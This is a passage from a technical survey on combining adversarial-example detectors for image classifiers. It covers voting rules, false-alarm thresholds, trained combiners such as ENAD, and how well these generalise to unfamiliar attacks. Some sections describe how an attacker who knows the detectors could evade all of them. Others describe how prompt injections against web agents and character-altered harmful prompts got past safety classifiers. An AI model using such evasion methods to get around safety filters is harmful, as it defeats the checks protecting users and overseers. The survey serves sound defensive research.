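Whitening also makes the two detectors more alike. If both use the same covariance matrix, the squared length of f\*(x) equals the Mahalanobis distance to μ_c. If the clean data followed a normal distribution, the SVM's boundary would be close to a sphere in the whitened space, and the two detectors would rank images in much the same order. The SVM can add information where the clean data have a more irregular shape.

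### Natural scene statistics

The three detectors above all read the classifier's hidden values. A detector based on natural scene statistics (NSS) reads the pixels. It relies on a regularity in photographs: after each pixel's brightness is adjusted for the average brightness and contrast around it, the results nearly follow a normal distribution. *FOVQA* (2021), a paper on measuring video quality, gives the formula:

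m(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + C)

I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. The local mean μ(i, j) and local standard deviation σ(i, j) are computed over a small window around that pixel, with the closest pixels weighted most heavily. C is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero.

Suppose C is 1 and a pixel is 4 levels brighter than its surroundings. In a patch of clear sky where σ is 1, m is 4/2 = 2. In a patch of grass where σ is 19, m is 4/20 = 0.2. An isolated change therefore stands out more in the smooth parts of a picture.

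*Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) uses these numbers to detect attacks. The method fits a generalised Gaussian curve to them, whose height at m is proportional to exp(−(|m|/β)^α). The parameter β sets the curve's width, and α sets its shape. Setting α = 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give a sharper peak and longer tails. To measure how neighbouring pixels vary together, the method also multiplies each m by that of a neighbouring pixel in the horizontal, vertical and two diagonal directions. The detector uses the parameters of the fitted curves to classify inputs as clean or adversarial.

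The NSS detector is supervised, and it can be less effective against attacks that differ from its training examples. Granese and colleagues trained one on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of about 0.031. It did well against attacks with the same norm and a similar budget, but its AUROC was only 76.1% against PGD attacks with an L1 budget of 40. It still did better overall than any of their four small detectors alone.

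The NSS detector's false alarms probably also differ from those of the other three detectors. Researchers use the same statistics to rate the quality of pictures and videos, so an NSS detector could flag a blurred or heavily compressed photograph even if its hidden values are normal. An owner should include such pictures in the clean test set before deciding that NSS complements the others.

### How much three detectors overlapped

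Craighero and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis, LID and SVM detectors on two common classifier designs, DenseNet and ResNet. They used four attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each pair of detectors, they counted how many adversarial images both, only one or neither caught.

The images caught by both detectors were generally the largest group, but a substantial number were caught by only one. This was true of the SVM and Mahalanobis detectors, despite their similarity, as well as of the other pairs. The detectors' scores also differed. In one setting examined in detail, DeepFool attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detectors ranked many images in a different order.

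Craighero and colleagues describe the detectors' predictions as "scarcely overlapping", which seems too strong because the largest group of inputs was caught by both. The counts do show that the detectors don't miss exactly the same inputs, but they are weaker evidence that each detector catches a special kind of attack.

Each detector flagged an image when its logistic regression gave a probability above 0.5, which doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates. Some of the images caught by only one detector may therefore have been caught because its threshold was in effect looser. Two copies of the same detector, trained on different images, would also disagree about some borderline cases. An owner can train two such copies and check whether two different detectors disagree much more often than the copies do.

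The detectors also had an advantage because each one's logistic regression was trained on clean images, images with random noise, and examples of the same attack it was later tested on. If the attack were unfamiliar, all three could fail together because their layer weights were fitted to examples of a different attack.

Different pairs did well in different settings, and ENAD, which combines all three detectors, beat each of them in most settings. The SVM was the best single detector in 12 of the 24 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. An owner with room for only two detectors might start with LID and either the SVM or Mahalanobis distance, since whitening makes the formulas of those last two similar. The owner should still count the overlap on their own classifier.

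### Which layers to read

The layer a detector reads can matter as much as its formula. Craighero and colleagues computed the AUROC of each detector at each layer separately. On DenseNet, the best layer depended on the attack:

| Attack | Layers with the highest AUROC on DenseNet |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Middle layers, on all three datasets |
| BIM | The last layer |
| DeepFool | Varied by dataset |
| Carlini-Wagner | Varied by dataset |

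The first two rows may differ because BIM takes many steps and can keep changing the input after the label has changed. This could leave the last layer's values unusually extreme, while FGSM's single step may disturb the earlier layers more than necessary. But the table covers only one classifier design, so the pattern may not hold for others.

Results differ on which layers are best for detection. Ma, Li and colleagues found that the gap in local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) between clean and adversarial images widened in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector often did better at earlier layers than at the last one, including against DeepFool on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. A layer chosen using one attack may therefore work poorly against another.

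An owner can also make members differ by having them read different layers of the classifier. Reading several layers takes little extra computation, because the classifier computes their values anyway. A Mahalanobis detector on an early layer and another on the last layer could miss different attacks even though they use the same formula. The overlap count works for such a pair as it does for two unrelated detectors.

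But reading more layers doesn't remove every shared weakness. Craighero and colleagues average each of a layer's channels over the whole image to keep the lists of hidden values short, and all three of their detectors use those averages. If an attack disturbs one corner of the image and produces an opposite disturbance in another, the averages might hardly change. None of the three detectors could then detect the attack at that layer, however different their formulas are.

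### Attackers who aim at both detectors

All of these overlap counts come from static attacks, in which the attacker ignores the detectors. A different static attack can change the counts. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID had trouble when they varied the attack's confidence setting and was ineffective against examples made on a different network. If LID fails on such examples, a table built from ordinary ones will overstate how many of the other detector's misses LID catches.

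An attacker who knows about the detectors causes a more basic problem, because independence only describes how two detectors behave on a particular collection of images. In the invented example, 4% of the images from a static attack got past both detectors. An attacker who targets both can search for more images like these, and needs only one that works.

An attacker with a private copy of both detectors can test many adversarial versions of one picture and submit only a version that passes. If each version had an independent 4% chance of passing, 50 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. Real attempts on the same picture aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors can also follow their gradients towards lower scores, which is usually far more efficient than guessing.

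How hard it is to evade several detectors at once depends on whether the conditions for passing them conflict. The Mahalanobis detector checks whether the hidden values are close to a class average, the SVM whether they lie inside the region that clean images occupy, and LID whether their neighbours are spread out as they are around a clean image. An attacker could meet all three conditions by making a picture of a truck produce almost the same hidden values as a clean picture of a ship. The classifier would then label it a ship, and all three detectors would accept it. This strategy could work even if the detectors had missed quite different inputs under static attacks.

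Craighero and colleagues didn't test this. Their hardest attack used high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples with L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, generated without taking the detectors into account. They argue that LID is hard to attack using gradients and that an ensemble containing it must be at least as hard to attack. But an attacker who copies the hidden values of a clean image doesn't need LID's gradient.

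An NSS detector would add a different constraint, because matching a ship's hidden values does not by itself keep the pixel statistics normal. The attacker would have to do both within the same perturbation budget. This is a better reason to pair NSS with a hidden-layer detector than low overlap on static attacks, though an attacker may still find images that meet both conditions.

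## Combining decisions by voting

Once an owner has chosen members that miss different inputs, the ensemble needs a combiner, the simplest of which is a vote. Each member applies its own threshold to decide whether to flag the input. With K members, the ensemble can reject the input if at least one member flags it (the any rule), if more than K/2 do (the majority rule), or if all K do (the all rule).

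None of these rules needs training, but a new member affects each one differently. If the old thresholds stay the same, adding a member can't lower the detection rate or the false positive rate under the "any" rule, and can't raise either rate under the "all" rule. Under the "majority" rule both rates can rise or fall, so a weak new detector can make the ensemble miss attacks that it used to catch.

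The voting rule also determines how many members an attacker who knows the ensemble has to get past. With five members, it is all five under the any rule, three under the majority rule and only one under the all rule. Getting past all of them is possible, as He and colleagues showed with an ensemble of three.

### Voting in MindArmour

MindArmour is a security library for MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework. Its EnsembleDetector class takes a list of detectors and a policy, which can be "any", "all" or "vote". The default is "vote", which is majority rule. The class runs each detector's detect() function on a batch of inputs, counts how many detectors flagged each input and applies the policy.

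With two members, the default policy of "more than half" requires both votes, so it is the same as "all". The documentation's example has two members and uses the default policy, so an owner who copies it gets the rule that catches the fewest attacks.

A new detector needs only a detect() function to join the ensemble, but its owner must fit it first because the ensemble class has no working fit() function. Fitting sets the detector's threshold. For example, MindSpore's detector based on reconstruction error has a default target false positive rate of 1%, but its threshold is 0 until someone fits it. An unfitted copy would probably flag almost every input, and the ensemble class doesn't check for this.

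A mismatch in output format can also make the ensemble miscount votes. The ensemble code treats the output of detect() as the positions of the flagged inputs, but according to MindSpore's documentation for these classes, *mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors*, a member returns a 0 or a 1 for every input. Suppose a member flags the third and fourth of four images. Their positions, counting from zero, are 2 and 3. If the member instead returns 0, 0, 1, 1, the code reads these as positions and counts a vote against the first and second images, which the member had passed. Because no error message appears, an owner should run each new member inside the ensemble on a small batch with a known answer.

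Detectors from other libraries need a few lines of conversion code. For example, detect() in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.evasion* returns a report along with a true-or-false value for each input.

### How false alarms add up

If five detectors each flag 5% of clean images independently, the chance that all five pass a clean image is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the "any" rule flags 22.6% of clean images. The table also shows how often each rule catches two attacks, one that each detector catches 80% of the time and one that each catches 30% of the time, again independently.

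| Rule | Clean images flagged | Caught, if each member catches 80% | Caught, if each member catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 22.6% | 99.97% | 83.2% |
| Majority | 0.12% | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| All | 0.00003% | 32.8% | 0.2% |

The majority rule does better than a single member against the first attack and worse against the second. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) connects this to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are independent and each has the same better-than-half chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as more voters are added. The TrojAI detectors look for malicious behaviour hidden in trained models, and the ensemble included only those that beat random guessing. The theorem also implies that if each voter is usually wrong, adding voters makes the majority wrong more often. An owner can check that members catch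 more than half of the known attacks, but a new attack may push most of them below half.

The table doesn't compare the three rules fairly, though, because they raise very different numbers of false alarms. For an ensemble of five independent members to flag 5% of clean images, each member could flag 1.0% under the any rule, 18.9% under the majority rule and 54.9% under the all rule. With the looser thresholds, members of a majority ensemble would catch more attacks than they do in the table. The any rule should still do better when one member clearly detects an attack and the others miss it entirely, but the majority rule has a better chance when an attack slightly raises every member's score.

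### Setting thresholds when false alarms overlap

Real detectors' false alarms are seldom independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives limits for the "any" rule that hold however the false alarms are related. The ensemble's false positive rate is at least that of its worst member and at most the sum of all the members' rates. With five members at 5% each, it lies between 5%, if they all flag the same clean images, and 25%, if no two flag the same one.

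The Bonferroni correction uses the upper limit to keep the total false positive rate at or below α. The owner sets each of the K members to a rate of α/K, which is 1% each for a total of 5% and five members. If false alarms are independent, the Šidák correction allows each member a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), or 1.02% in this example. The Bonferroni correction allows almost as high a rate and also works when false alarms aren't independent. The members' rates can differ, provided they add up to no more than α. For example, an owner could give 3% to the most useful member and 0.5% to each of the other four.

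*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in an ensemble that detects fingerprint queries, which are inputs that a model's owner sends to check whether a hosting company has tampered with the model. Each of the five members specialises in one way of making fingerprints. The ensemble converts each member's score into a percentile, the share of genuine inputs with lower scores, and flags a query if its highest percentile is above 1 − α/K. With α at 5%, a query is flagged if at least one member places it in the top 1%. The measured false positive rate averaged 3.3%, below the 5% target. If each member had independently flagged exactly 1% of genuine inputs, the rate would have been 4.9%, so some of the members' false alarms probably fell on the same inputs.

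Adding a sixth member would lower each member's share from 1% to 0.83%, so the existing members would detect slightly fewer adversarial examples. Strict thresholds are also harder to set accurately because they depend on few images. With 1,000 clean images, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores.

Leong's own experiment shows how easy it is to overlook the false alarms that extra detectors can add. It used 49 harmful text prompts with added characters that got them past a safety classifier. Other classifiers served as detectors, and each raised an alarm if the gap between its score and the safety classifier's was larger than the gap on 95% of clean inputs. The best detector caught 46 of the 49 prompts, the best pair caught 48, and all three also caught 48. Leong didn't tighten the thresholds when adding detectors, so the upper limit on the combined false positive rate rose from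 about 5% to 10% and then 15%. The second detector may have been worth adding, but in this test the third could add only false alarms.

### Any against majority on web pages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, compared the any and majority rules for detecting prompt injection against web agents. A web agent is an AI system that browses and clicks on a user's behalf, and a prompt injection is material planted in a page to make the agent do something else. Liu and colleagues combined five text detectors and tested them on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text. They separately combined five image detectors and tested them on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images.

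| Input | Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Text | Any of five | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Text | Majority of five | 5.9% | 0% |
| Images | Best single detector | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Images | Any of five | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Images | Majority of five | 1.2% | 0% |

The majority rule failed because most members were weak. Two of the five text detectors never caught an attack, so a majority required all three of the others to agree. The any rule caught more attacks than the best single detector but also raised many more false alarms. For images, the four extra members increased detection by 11.6 percentage points and false alarms by 13.6. An owner who expects few attacks would be better off with the best detector alone.

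The independence formula gives a false-alarm rate of 13.9% when applied to the image detectors' separate rates, close to the measured 13.8%. The same formula applies to a page with several parts. The any rule flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports, and pages had an average of 6.7 such items. Liu and colleagues estimate that the rule would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages, assuming independence.

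Most of these attacks add readable instructions or visible pop-ups, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. The closest match is WebInject, which changes a page's pixels too slightly for people to notice. The any rule flagged 12.8% of WebInject screenshots but 16.8% of clean ones, so its alarms were no evidence of an attack. Voting can't help when none of the member detectors provides useful evidence. The any rule did better on product photographs with faint perturbations, flagging 28.9% of them and 4.4% of clean pictures.

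Liu and colleagues didn't adjust the thresholds to give the two rules equal false positive rates. That would be hard with some of the ensemble members, which are language models that output only yes or no.

### Three rules on spam messages

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested all three rules on text-message spam. They call the any rule "minority" and the all rule "consensus". They altered spam messages but kept them readable to people, then ran them through seven publicly available spam filters. The table shows the share caught.

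| Change to the spam message | Any | Majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.2% | 78.4% |
| Space inserted into a word | 94.9% | 56.9% | 24.7% |
| Invisible characters added | 99.7% | 73.7% | 5.1% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 83.4% | 24.7% | 7.9% |

The three rules differ much more on altered messages than on ordinary spam. An owner who tested a majority ensemble only on ordinary spam would see it catch 97.2% and might not realize how much worse it does on altered messages.

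Salman and colleagues also trained seven filters and compared ensembles of the best three, the best five and all seven. On messages with an extra letter in a word, the any rule caught 98.2% with each ensemble. The majority rule caught 89.5% with three members, 67.9% with five and 35.0% with seven. Four of the seven filters caught fewer than half of these messages, so they could outvote the other three. This decline is the reverse of the improvement that Condorcet's theorem predicts when members are usually right, and it is a serious problem for an ensemble that is meant to grow.

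Under the any rule, the seven public filters together flagged 13.9% of legitimate messages. This falls within the limits that Leong gives, since one filter flagged 13.0% by itself and the seven separate rates add up to 15.5%. Without that filter, the other six could flag at most 2.5% of legitimate messages, the sum of their rates. They would still catch at least 70.9% of the messages with look-alike letters, because one of them catches that many by itself. Removing a filter that raises many false alarms can therefore be better than switching to the majority rule, which caught only 24.7% of the messages with look-alike letters.

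Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or all rule for bank messages and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm. The advice is sensible, but they report ensemble false positive rates only for the any rule, so we can't tell from their results which rule catches more at the same false positive rate.

These messages are closer to adversarial images than most prompt injections are, since the changes are small and meant to cause a misclassification. But the filters vote on whether a message is spam, not whether it has been altered, and they can still recognise the spam that the changes leave intact. An image detector has to find traces of the alteration itself, so the high detection rates under the any rule may not carry over to images. Weak members should still harm a majority vote, because that effect follows from how votes are counted.

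### What a vote discards

Voting ignores how far each member's score is from the threshold. Suppose five members score images from 0 to 1 and flag anything above 0.9. One image scores 0.89 with all five. Another scores 0.91 with one member and 0.1 with the other four. The any rule flags the second image and passes the first, although five scores just under the threshold may well be stronger evidence than one just over it. Averaging would rank the first image higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.26 for the second. Seldon's library for detecting unusual inputs averages its members' scores by default, and can first put them on a common scale.

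An ordinary vote also counts every member equally, however reliable each one is. *FIBER* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, includes a majority vote of this kind among 14 detectors as a baseline. Weighted votes can account for differences in reliability. If members vote independently and a member is right with probability p on clean and adversarial inputs alike, its ideal weight is log(p/(1 − p)). A member that is right 90% of the time then outweighs five that are right 60% of the time, with a weight of 2.20 against their total of 2.03.

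A detector's reliability depends on the attack, and a fixed voting weight can't reflect that. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a text detector called PromptGuard caught every instruction that one attack hid in a page's code, but none that another attack posted as comments. PromptGuard's failure to flag a text is therefore good evidence against the first attack and no evidence against the second, yet its vote counts the same in both cases.

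## Combining scores with a trained model

A trained combiner learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each member's raw score. Unlike a vote, it can flag an image that scores just below every member's threshold. It can also combine scores on different scales, because the weights adjust for them. However, *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Fusion of Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), a paper on recognising faked voices, points out that learned weights take more data than a fixed rule. With adversarial examples, the owner also has to decide which attacks to include in the training data, and this choice can matter more than the type of combiner.

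### How ENAD works

ENAD, the ensemble by Craighero and colleagues, combines the Mahalanobis, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and one-class SVM detectors using logistic regression.

To train and test the model, Craighero and colleagues start with test images that the classifier labels correctly. They add two sets of the same size, one of images with random noise that doesn't change the label and one of adversarial examples from a single attack. They count both clean and noisy images as benign, which discourages the detector from treating every small change as an attack. They use one part of the data to fit the weights, another to choose the detectors' settings and a third for the final test.

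Each detector scores an image at several layers of the classifier. With four layers, as in the DenseNet tests, an image gets 12 scores. Craighero and colleagues tune each detector separately before combining them. They use the validation images to choose the SVM's settings, LID's number of neighbours and the size of the Mahalanobis detector's pixel shift. Because the detectors are tuned separately, adding one doesn't change the others' settings, although the combiner still needs new weights.

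When a detector works alone, it has its own logistic regression to combine its layers. ENAD leaves these out and fits one regression to all 12 scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁e₁ + … + β₁₂e₁₂))

Here p is the estimated probability that the image is adversarial, e₁ to e₁₂ are the scores, and the β values are the learned weights. A higher sum gives a lower probability. In ENAD, low SVM scores, low Mahalanobis scores and high LID scores suggest an adversarial image. Low Mahalanobis scores are suspicious because ENAD keeps the minus sign that Lee and colleagues put in front of the distance. The SVM and Mahalanobis weights should therefore tend to be positive and the LID weights negative.

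Here is an invented example with only one layer. Suppose β₀ is 7 and the weights are 1 for the SVM, 0.05 for Mahalanobis and −1 for LID. An adversarial image scores −0.5, −30 and 9, so the sum is

7 + 1 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × (−30) − 1 × 9 = −4

and p is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. ENAD flags anything above 50%. A clean image with scores of 0.2, −12 and 5 has a sum of 1.6 and a probability of 16.8%, so it passes.

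The 98.2% probability depends on the mix of training images, a third of which are adversarial. If only 1 in 10,000 inputs were adversarial, the same scores would imply a probability of about 1%. Adjusting for this wouldn't change the order in which ENAD ranks images, so it wouldn't affect AUROC. But in ordinary traffic, an output of 50% doesn't mean that an image is as likely as not to be adversarial, so an owner should set the threshold using the false positive rate on clean images.

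### Results on the attack used in training

Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD on the same 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack as its members, again training on the attack used in the test. ENAD did better than all three members in 22 of the 24 combinations.

The largest gains were against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks that the members detected least well. For example, on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ENAD had an AUROC of 92.15% against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 88.95% for the best member, which reduced the shortfall from 100% by 29%. Against easier attacks, some members already had AUROCs close to 100%, so there was little room for improvement.

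Craighero and colleagues gave the scores to AutoGluon, a more elaborate combiner that trains neural networks, boosted trees and other models and combines them. They included it to estimate the best achievable result, but it never outperformed ENAD. This suggests that most of ENAD's remaining errors on known attacks come from the scores, so a new kind of score would help more than a new way of weighting the old ones. Majority voting did worse than ENAD and AutoGluon in almost all settings.

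The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also found that a trained combiner benefits from varied members. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, made better predictions when they used trojan detectors from several teams instead of just one. Using fewer detectors made little difference in one round, where five selected detectors had a cross-entropy loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) of 0.149, compared with 0.148 for all of them. In another round, the smaller selection also seemed to prevent the occasional poor result that came with using every detector.

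### When the attack is unfamiliar

Craighero and colleagues also fitted all the weights and settings on FGSM, which needs the least computation of the four attacks, and tested the detectors on the other three, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. This test is more realistic because an attacker may use an attack that isn't in the training data. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ENAD's AUROC against BIM was 60.27%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The Mahalanobis detector, one of the detectors ENAD combines, reached 98.11% on its own.

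LID seems to have caused much of the loss in performance. In this setting, LID alone had an AUROC of 99.29% on FGSM but 31.45% on BIM, so it tended to score BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The invented weights from above show how this can spoil the total. Suppose a BIM image has the same SVM and Mahalanobis scores as the adversarial image that ENAD flagged, −0.5 and −30, but its LID is 3 instead of 9. The sum is now

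7 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 3 = 2

so p is 11.9%, lower than the clean image's 16.8%. Two of the three detectors still give suspicious scores, but LID has so much weight that it cancels them out.

The FGSM examples contain no evidence against such a large weight, which is the right choice for them if LID separates them almost perfectly. If several scores separate the training images well, the data offer little basis for preferring the one that will also work on BIM. Lee and colleagues, whose Mahalanobis detector uses the same kind of regression, argue that training protects against useless layers by giving them weights near zero. This works for scores that are useless on the training attack, but not for a score like LID, which was useful on FGSM and misleading on BIM.

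A score can reverse direction between two attacks that leave an image in different places. FGSM's single step may leave the image where the classifier is unsure, while BIM can continue until the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class. In the clearest example, Ma, Li and colleagues tested the random-switching detector that had held up best against Carlini and Wagner. They trained it on a one-step attack and tested it on a version of BIM that continues after the label has changed. Its AUROC was 2.65%, which means the measurement separated the two groups very well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign would have given an AUROC of 97.35%.

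### How general the failure is

The collapse on BIM was an extreme case, but ENAD also did slightly worse on average than two of its members. The table covers all 18 combinations of network, dataset and unfamiliar attack.

| | ENAD | SVM alone | Mahalanobis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 87.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| Combinations in which it did best | 7 | 9 | 2 |

On SVHN, ENAD was below both of these members in all six combinations.

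Craighero and colleagues summarise the test more favourably, writing that either ENAD or the SVM did best in almost all settings, "further demonstrating the robustness of our approach". One or the other did lead in 16 of the 18 settings, but the SVM is one of the detectors that ENAD combines, and it led more often than ENAD did. The results are therefore good evidence for their new SVM detector but weak evidence for combining it with the others by logistic regression. They do conclude that the best weights depend on the attack, and they advise "extreme caution" about training a detector meant for real use.

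Mahalanobis distance isn't always the best choice for an owner who has only FGSM examples. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) also fitted the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM and reported an AUROC of 98.27% on BIM for the same dataset and type of network, so the earlier result seems solid. But in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019), a Mahalanobis detector fitted on FGSM examples from CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of only 52.94% on PGD, a close relative of BIM, while LID reached 64.49%. An owner with only FGSM examples couldn't have known in advance which member to choose, so comparing ENAD with its best member on each attack is somewhat unfair to ENAD.

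The evidence on LID is also mixed. Ma, Li and colleagues found that LID trained on a one-step attack accurately detected more complex attacks on CIFAR-10. But LID generalised worst overall in the 2019 tests, and *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) found that it did poorly on every dataset when trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on PGD. These papers used different attack strengths and layers, and either difference could affect the result.

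Trained combiners have the same problem in at least one other field. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct private records from synthetic data, used logistic regression to learn which of several methods to trust for which records. The regression did better than averaging the methods but worse than the best single method. The paper's explanation is that the regression learned its weights from synthetic records, which differ from the real records it had to work on.

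### What the journal version changed

The ENAD preprint dates from November 2021 and was last revised in February 2022, and the journal version appeared in 2023. The main result changed little. In the journal version, Craighero and colleagues add F1 to the earlier measures and report that ENAD did best in 21 of the 24 combinations, down from 22. In the other three, it was within one percentage point of the best.

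The journal version adds the comparisons with voting and AutoGluon, and one with JTLA, the detector proposed in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. JTLA also scores each layer, but it learns only from clean images. ENAD did better than JTLA in every combination when it trained on the attack it would face, and in 7 of 12 when it trained only on FGSM. JTLA's results don't depend on a choice of training attack, so most of ENAD's advantage seems to come from training on the attack it will face. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Craighero and colleagues fitted the detectors with fewer images and different layers than JTLA's inventors did.

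The most useful addition is a harder test against high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples with an L∞ budget. Craighero and colleagues trained every detector on each of the original four attacks in turn, then tested it at each budget on 800 of these examples and equal numbers of clean and noisy images. On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, all the detectors failed after training on FGSM. They did better after training on DeepFool or ordinary Carlini-Wagner, and ENAD then had the best overall results. With Carlini-Wagner as the training attack, ENAD ranked first in this setting and second in all the others, while LID and Mahalanobis were unstable. The ensemble therefore has some advantage on unfamiliar attacks if it is trained on a suitable attack.

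The journal version discusses adaptive attacks but, like the preprint, doesn't run one against the detectors.

### X-Ensemble's random forest

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, use a random forest as the combiner in X-Ensemble. Each tree applies a series of tests to the members' outputs, such as whether one of them is above 0.7, and the next test can depend on the previous result. The forest can therefore treat a member's output differently depending on the other members' outputs, which a weighted sum can't do. Wang and colleagues also chose it because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, though that alone doesn't show that it stops an adaptive attack.

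Four of the five members read interpretation maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influenced the classifier's answer, and the fifth reads the image itself. Each of the four uses a map calculated in a different way. The idea is that gradient attacks tend to change influential pixels most, which leaves traces in the map. To test this, Wang and colleagues set the most influential 5% of pixels in adversarial images to zero. The share of DeepFool examples that still fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 63.7%, and the share for Carlini-Wagner fell to 66.5%.

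Each member of X-Ensemble is a small neural network that classifies images as clean, altered by an L2 attack, or altered by an L∞ attack. The forest combines the members' outputs into a single answer, clean or adversarial. X-Ensemble needs adversarial examples to train both the members and the forest, whereas in ENAD only the combiner and the settings depend on them.

Wang and colleagues first trained the forest on all eight attacks used in the test. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC matched the best member's for five attacks and was one or two percentage points lower for the other three. But the best member changed from attack to attack, so the forest benefits an owner who doesn't know which of the known attacks is coming. The forest's lowest AUROC was 98%, while the members' lowest ranged from 83% to 92%.

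The forest's advantage disappeared on examples that were made to fool a different classifier but also fooled this one. Its lowest AUROC on these examples was 79%, while three of the five members never went below 80%. The same eight algorithms made the examples, so changing the network they were made with was enough to remove the advantage.

Wang and colleagues also varied the training attacks. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 against untargeted attacks that were not in the training data. DDN has an L2 budget, and the few-pixel attack changes at most three pixels.

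| Training attacks | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Few-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 100% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepFool only | 39% | 97% | 98% | 77% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 100% | 98% | 99% | 83% |

When trained on FGSM alone, X-Ensemble detected PGD perfectly but was no better than guessing on the other attacks. ENAD had similar trouble after training on FGSM, although the combiner and the evidence are quite different. Training X-Ensemble on DeepFool alone gave the opposite pattern, and the AUROC on PGD was again below 50%. The forest's flexibility didn't prevent either failure, but adding a second attack to the training did.

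The last row makes unfamiliar attacks look easier to detect than they are. PGD is closely related to FGSM, and DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN are all designed to keep the L2 distance small, so each of the first three test attacks resembled an attack in the training data. The few-pixel attack did not, and X-Ensemble scored 83% on it, only slightly better than the 81% of PixelDefend, an older detector it was meant to improve on.

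Interpretation maps may also be less dependable than they appear from these numbers. Craighero and colleagues tested ExAD, another ensemble that reads such maps, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its best F1 was about 73%, against FGSM, and it did much worse against the other attacks. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because ExAD differs from X-Ensemble in its maps and its training. Still, owners should test members that use interpretation maps on their own classifier before relying on them.

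### AMDS's weights for each kind of attack

If the best weights depend on the attack, a combiner could keep several sets of weights and choose between them. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tries this in network intrusion detection, where six classifiers label traffic records as harmless or as one of several kinds of intrusion. An adversarial example here is a record with slightly altered numbers.

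AMDS adds up three signals, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = α × entropy + β × disagreement + γ × anomaly

Entropy is high when the classifiers' combined prediction is uncertain. Disagreement measures how much their individual predictions vary, and anomaly is the Mahalanobis distance from harmless traffic. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Olukola and Rahimi chose the weights that gave the highest AUROC, first for each attack and then for all attacks together. Injection adds random noise to each number in the record, and morphing shifts each number by a fixed amount.

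| Attack | Entropy | Disagreement | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.260 | 0.528 | 0.212 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.306 | 0.434 | 0.261 |
| Injection | 0.433 | 0.360 | 0.207 |
| Morphing | 0.454 | 0.013 | 0.533 |
| All attacks together | 0.163 | 0.333 | 0.504 |

Disagreement has more than half the weight in the best combination for FGSM but almost none in the best combination for morphing. A combiner trained only on FGSM would therefore give disagreement far more weight than is best for morphing.

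AMDS first uses the anomaly signal to predict the category of attack. If the signal is above 0.5, it selects attacks that shift the data, such as injection and morphing. Otherwise, it selects gradient attacks, such as FGSM. It then recalculates the score with weights averaged over that category. The prediction was right for all seven attacks in the test, because the average anomaly signal was between 0.68 and 0.85 for the shifting attacks and between 0.15 and 0.25 for the gradient attacks.

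Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUROC of 94.2% for the two-stage method, compared with 77.1% for weights fitted to each attack and 57.9% for the single set of general weights. These numbers are hard to reconcile with others in the paper, where the general weights have an AUROC of 97.1%. The gradient-category weights have an AUROC of 70.2% by themselves, yet the two-stage method reaches 94.3% on FGSM by applying those same weights to FGSM records.

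The detection rates also cast doubt on the AUROC. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to flag 10% of clean traffic, and AMDS then flagged 2.4% of FGSM records, fewer than the 10% that random flagging would catch. With those two rates, the AUROC could be at most 0.1 × 2.4% + 0.9 × 100%, or 90.2%. The figures may describe different parts of the system, since a fast first check lets confident predictions through without scoring them. In that case, the AUROC is a poor guide to how many attacks the complete system catches.

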